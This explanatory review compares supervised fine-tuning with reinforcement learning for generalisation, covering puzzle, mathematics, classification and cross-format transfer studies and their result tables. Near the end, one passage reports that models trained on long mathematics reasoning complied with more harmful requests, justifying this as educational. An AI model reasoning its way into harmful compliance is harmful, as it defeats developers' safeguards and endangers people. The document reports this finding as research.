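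The researchers then built a fake test in which the prompt asked for answers in numbers but only the old words counted as correct. Qwen2.5-7B solved 93% of these puzzles, almost as many as in the ordinary test. It had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that defined the moves, because that part had never varied in training.

Varying the names of the moves and the values of the cards during training fixed much of this. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B succeeded after each kind of training. "Reasoning" means the training answers included written steps.

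| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, familiar | Values 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, one prompt | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% | 0% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% | 1% |
| Reasoning, one prompt | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% | 26% |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% | 29% |
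| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the rule, but did not help with numbers above 10, which were missing from its training. Written reasoning helped with those numbers and with most of the harder puzzles. Supervised training with both varied prompts and written reasoning beat reinforcement learning in every column. For the other model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning still scored higher on five cards, 37% to 23%.

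The comparison is less fair to reinforcement learning than it appears from the table. On familiar Sokoban puzzles, Llama scored only 43% after reinforcement learning and 99% after the best supervised training, so its reinforcement learning run had clearly gone badly. The supervised models also learned from written reasoning by Qwen3-8B, which had itself been trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so they were copying solutions that reinforcement learning had helped to find.

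### Longer training and more solutions

Supervised training can also look worse than it is because researchers stop it too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on some other subjects and had become worse at following instructions. With longer training, many scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting level. After eight passes, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its score on a programming test from 37.5% to 55.1%.

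With the number of training steps fixed, repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. Eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass through all 20,480 gave 46.8%. Solution quality also mattered. Training on short human-written solutions to the same problems, some with missing steps, lowered the score to 38.4%.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. Supervised training did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on other abilities were mixed. They don't claim that supervised training is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation.

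Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that supervised training typically gets one solution per problem, while reinforcement learning generates eight in their setup. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks in other areas. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem did worse, but using about 39,000 correct solutions nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, which brought the total to the number reinforcement learning had used, closed it. Supervised training on the best mixture of solutions, 90% from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, did better than reinforcement learning.

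Part of the original gap may come from how the models formatted their answers. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%, the untrained model scored 9.2% and the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. The model trained only on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. A score so far below guessing suggests that the marking program often could not find an answer in what the model wrote.

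Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They had another model label the method in each solution and found 138 methods, many of them uncommon. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them.

They also proved a version of this for a very small network. Each type of question has K solution methods, and a shifted question can be solved by only one of them. For large K, supervised training almost always succeeds if that method appears in at least 1/log K of the training answers. If it appears in at most 1/K of them, the chance of success is at most one half. With 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. With reinforcement learning, the same network learns every method, but only because the proof assumes that all correct answers are rewarded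 at once. In practice, reinforcement learning can reward only the methods that the model tries.

The original claim holds, but more narrowly than it was stated. Reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised training on bare answers to one fixed prompt, or on one solution per problem. These studies do not show that copying answers prevents generalisation. But in two of them, the best supervised data came largely from models already trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning may still be the practical way to find good solutions.

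None of these experiments trained a model to assign labels. The one that changed the card values is the closest to classification, because a moderation policy can also change while the posts stay the same. A classifier trained under one policy could learn to ignore the policy text, just as the Sokoban model ignored the new names. Varying the policy during training may help. It worked for PolicyShiftGuard, but reinforcement learning on changed image policies barely improved the model in the study by Piao and colleagues.

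### Does reasoning help a classifier?

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested written reasoning on classification. They compared seven strategies, including answering directly, on five datasets covering news topics, question types, film-review sentiment, irony and sarcasm. The abstract mentions ten models, but the paper lists nine. The models received no examples or further training.

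The table shows macro F1 for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 on two of the datasets. The last column compares how much text the model processes on the news task with how much it processes for a direct answer. It is calculated from the paper's efficiency scores.

| Strategy | News topics | Sarcasm | Tokens, relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 81.5 | 53.7 | 1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.4 | 60.6 | about 5 |
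| Vote among several chains of reasoning | 85.1 | 58.7 | about 25 |
| Search through a tree of partial reasoning | 65.4 | 60.8 | about 80 |
| Graph that merges lines of reasoning | 80.2 | 62.1 | about 50 |
| Vote among separate cues | 84.0 | 59.7 | about 12 |
| Long reasoning | 86.3 | 64.0 | about 12 |

Long reasoning gave the best result on both tasks. The tree search used the most compute and lowered the news score by 16 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that branching adds noise when a task does not need several steps. Detecting sarcasm takes more reasoning than identifying a news story's topic, because the topic is usually clear from the words, while sarcasm often means the opposite of what it says.

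Other large models benefited less consistently. Each cell gives macro F1 for a direct answer, then for long reasoning.

| Model | Access | News topics | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight | 81.5 → 86.3 | 71.5 → 78.2 | 53.7 → 64.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | open-weight | 84.8 → 87.0 | 71.6 → 80.1 | 56.4 → 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 87.9 → 87.7 | 85.9 → 87.8 | 75.0 → 79.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 85.3 → 84.9 | 79.3 → 77.7 | 67.0 → 66.3 |
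| Qwen3-Max | closed | 87.9 → 88.2 | 79.0 → 75.5 | 61.9 → 61.1 |

Reasoning improved the two open-weight models on all three tasks. It cut DeepSeek's gap behind GPT-5.2 on irony from 14 points to 10, so it accounts for some but not most of the difference between them. Gemini gained nothing, possibly because it was already reasoning. Its "direct" answers on the news task used over seven times as many tokens as DeepSeek's, according to the paper's efficiency scores.

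Results for small models were more erratic. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's sarcasm score from 62.1 to 52.2. The tree search, which lowered scores so much on news topics, raised Qwen3-8B's sarcasm score from 32.0 with direct answers to 67.7. But those direct answers were right less often than random guessing would be on a task with two labels, so reasoning must have corrected a strong bias towards one label, which may explain much of the gain.

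These are all long-standing public tests with no defined shift, so they show whether reasoning helps with classification, not whether it helps with unfamiliar inputs. Long reasoning was also limited to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a current reasoning model.

### Reasoning under different kinds of shift

Evidence on shifted inputs comes mainly from reasoning tasks. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same mathematics solutions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model copied the look of its training examples and failed when a problem required something else. It gained little or got worse on every test, and it kept writing very long answers. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved somewhat, and the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly.

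Larger models could even apply reasoning habits learned from a toy game to other tasks. The researchers trained models on worked solutions to Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA-Diamond and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming, though it got slightly worse at following instructions. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, gained less than a point on one of the two mathematics tests. What a model already knows therefore seems to matter more than its size.

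A change of format can be harder for a model than a change of difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) asked models for the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks when some can run in parallel. If boiling water takes five minutes, finding cups takes two and pouring takes one, the answer is six minutes, because the cups can be found while the water boils. They wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph and as code, and the same procedure solves all three versions.

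The researchers trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one format and tested them on all three. Models trained only on graphs did well on graphs but hardly improved on the same problems in ordinary language. They often just added up all the times, which would give eight minutes in the example. Three kinds of supervised training and GRPO all failed to transfer reliably between formats, and larger models transferred no better. When the researchers trained Qwen models on simpler problems and tested them on more complex ones in the same format, every method except supervised training on bare answers improved the results, and GRPO generalised best.

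Training on graphs helped when it came before training on ordinary language. With GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78.2% after 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language, compared with 69.8% after 80 steps on ordinary language alone. The same order had almost no benefit in supervised training on answers alone.

The closed GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, also scored 78.2%. But when the researchers rewrote the problems in African American Vernacular English, the small model fell to 57.3% and GPT-4o only to 72.4%. A small specialised model can therefore match a closed one on inputs like those it was trained on and still drop much further when the wording changes.

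Reasoning can also carry over to cases where developers don't want it, including the classification problem of deciding whether to refuse a request. After training on long mathematics solutions, the models that Ren and colleagues tested complied with many more harmful requests. Their reasoning often justified complying, for instance by concluding that the answer was for educational purposes. The researchers found such justifications in 67.3% of responses, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6.3% before training.

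### What is known of the closed developers' methods

Guo and colleagues describe OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 as models that learned long reasoning through reinforcement learning, so the general approach is not exclusive to closed developers. DeepSeek has published GRPO, the algorithm it used for R1, and several of the academic studies above also used it.

Closed developers have disclosed much less about the tasks they train on, how they score answers and how many attempts they generate. Varied prompts and a wide range of solutions often mattered more than the choice between supervised and reinforcement learning in the experiments with open-weight models. The training tasks that closed developers buy or build may therefore matter more than their algorithms.
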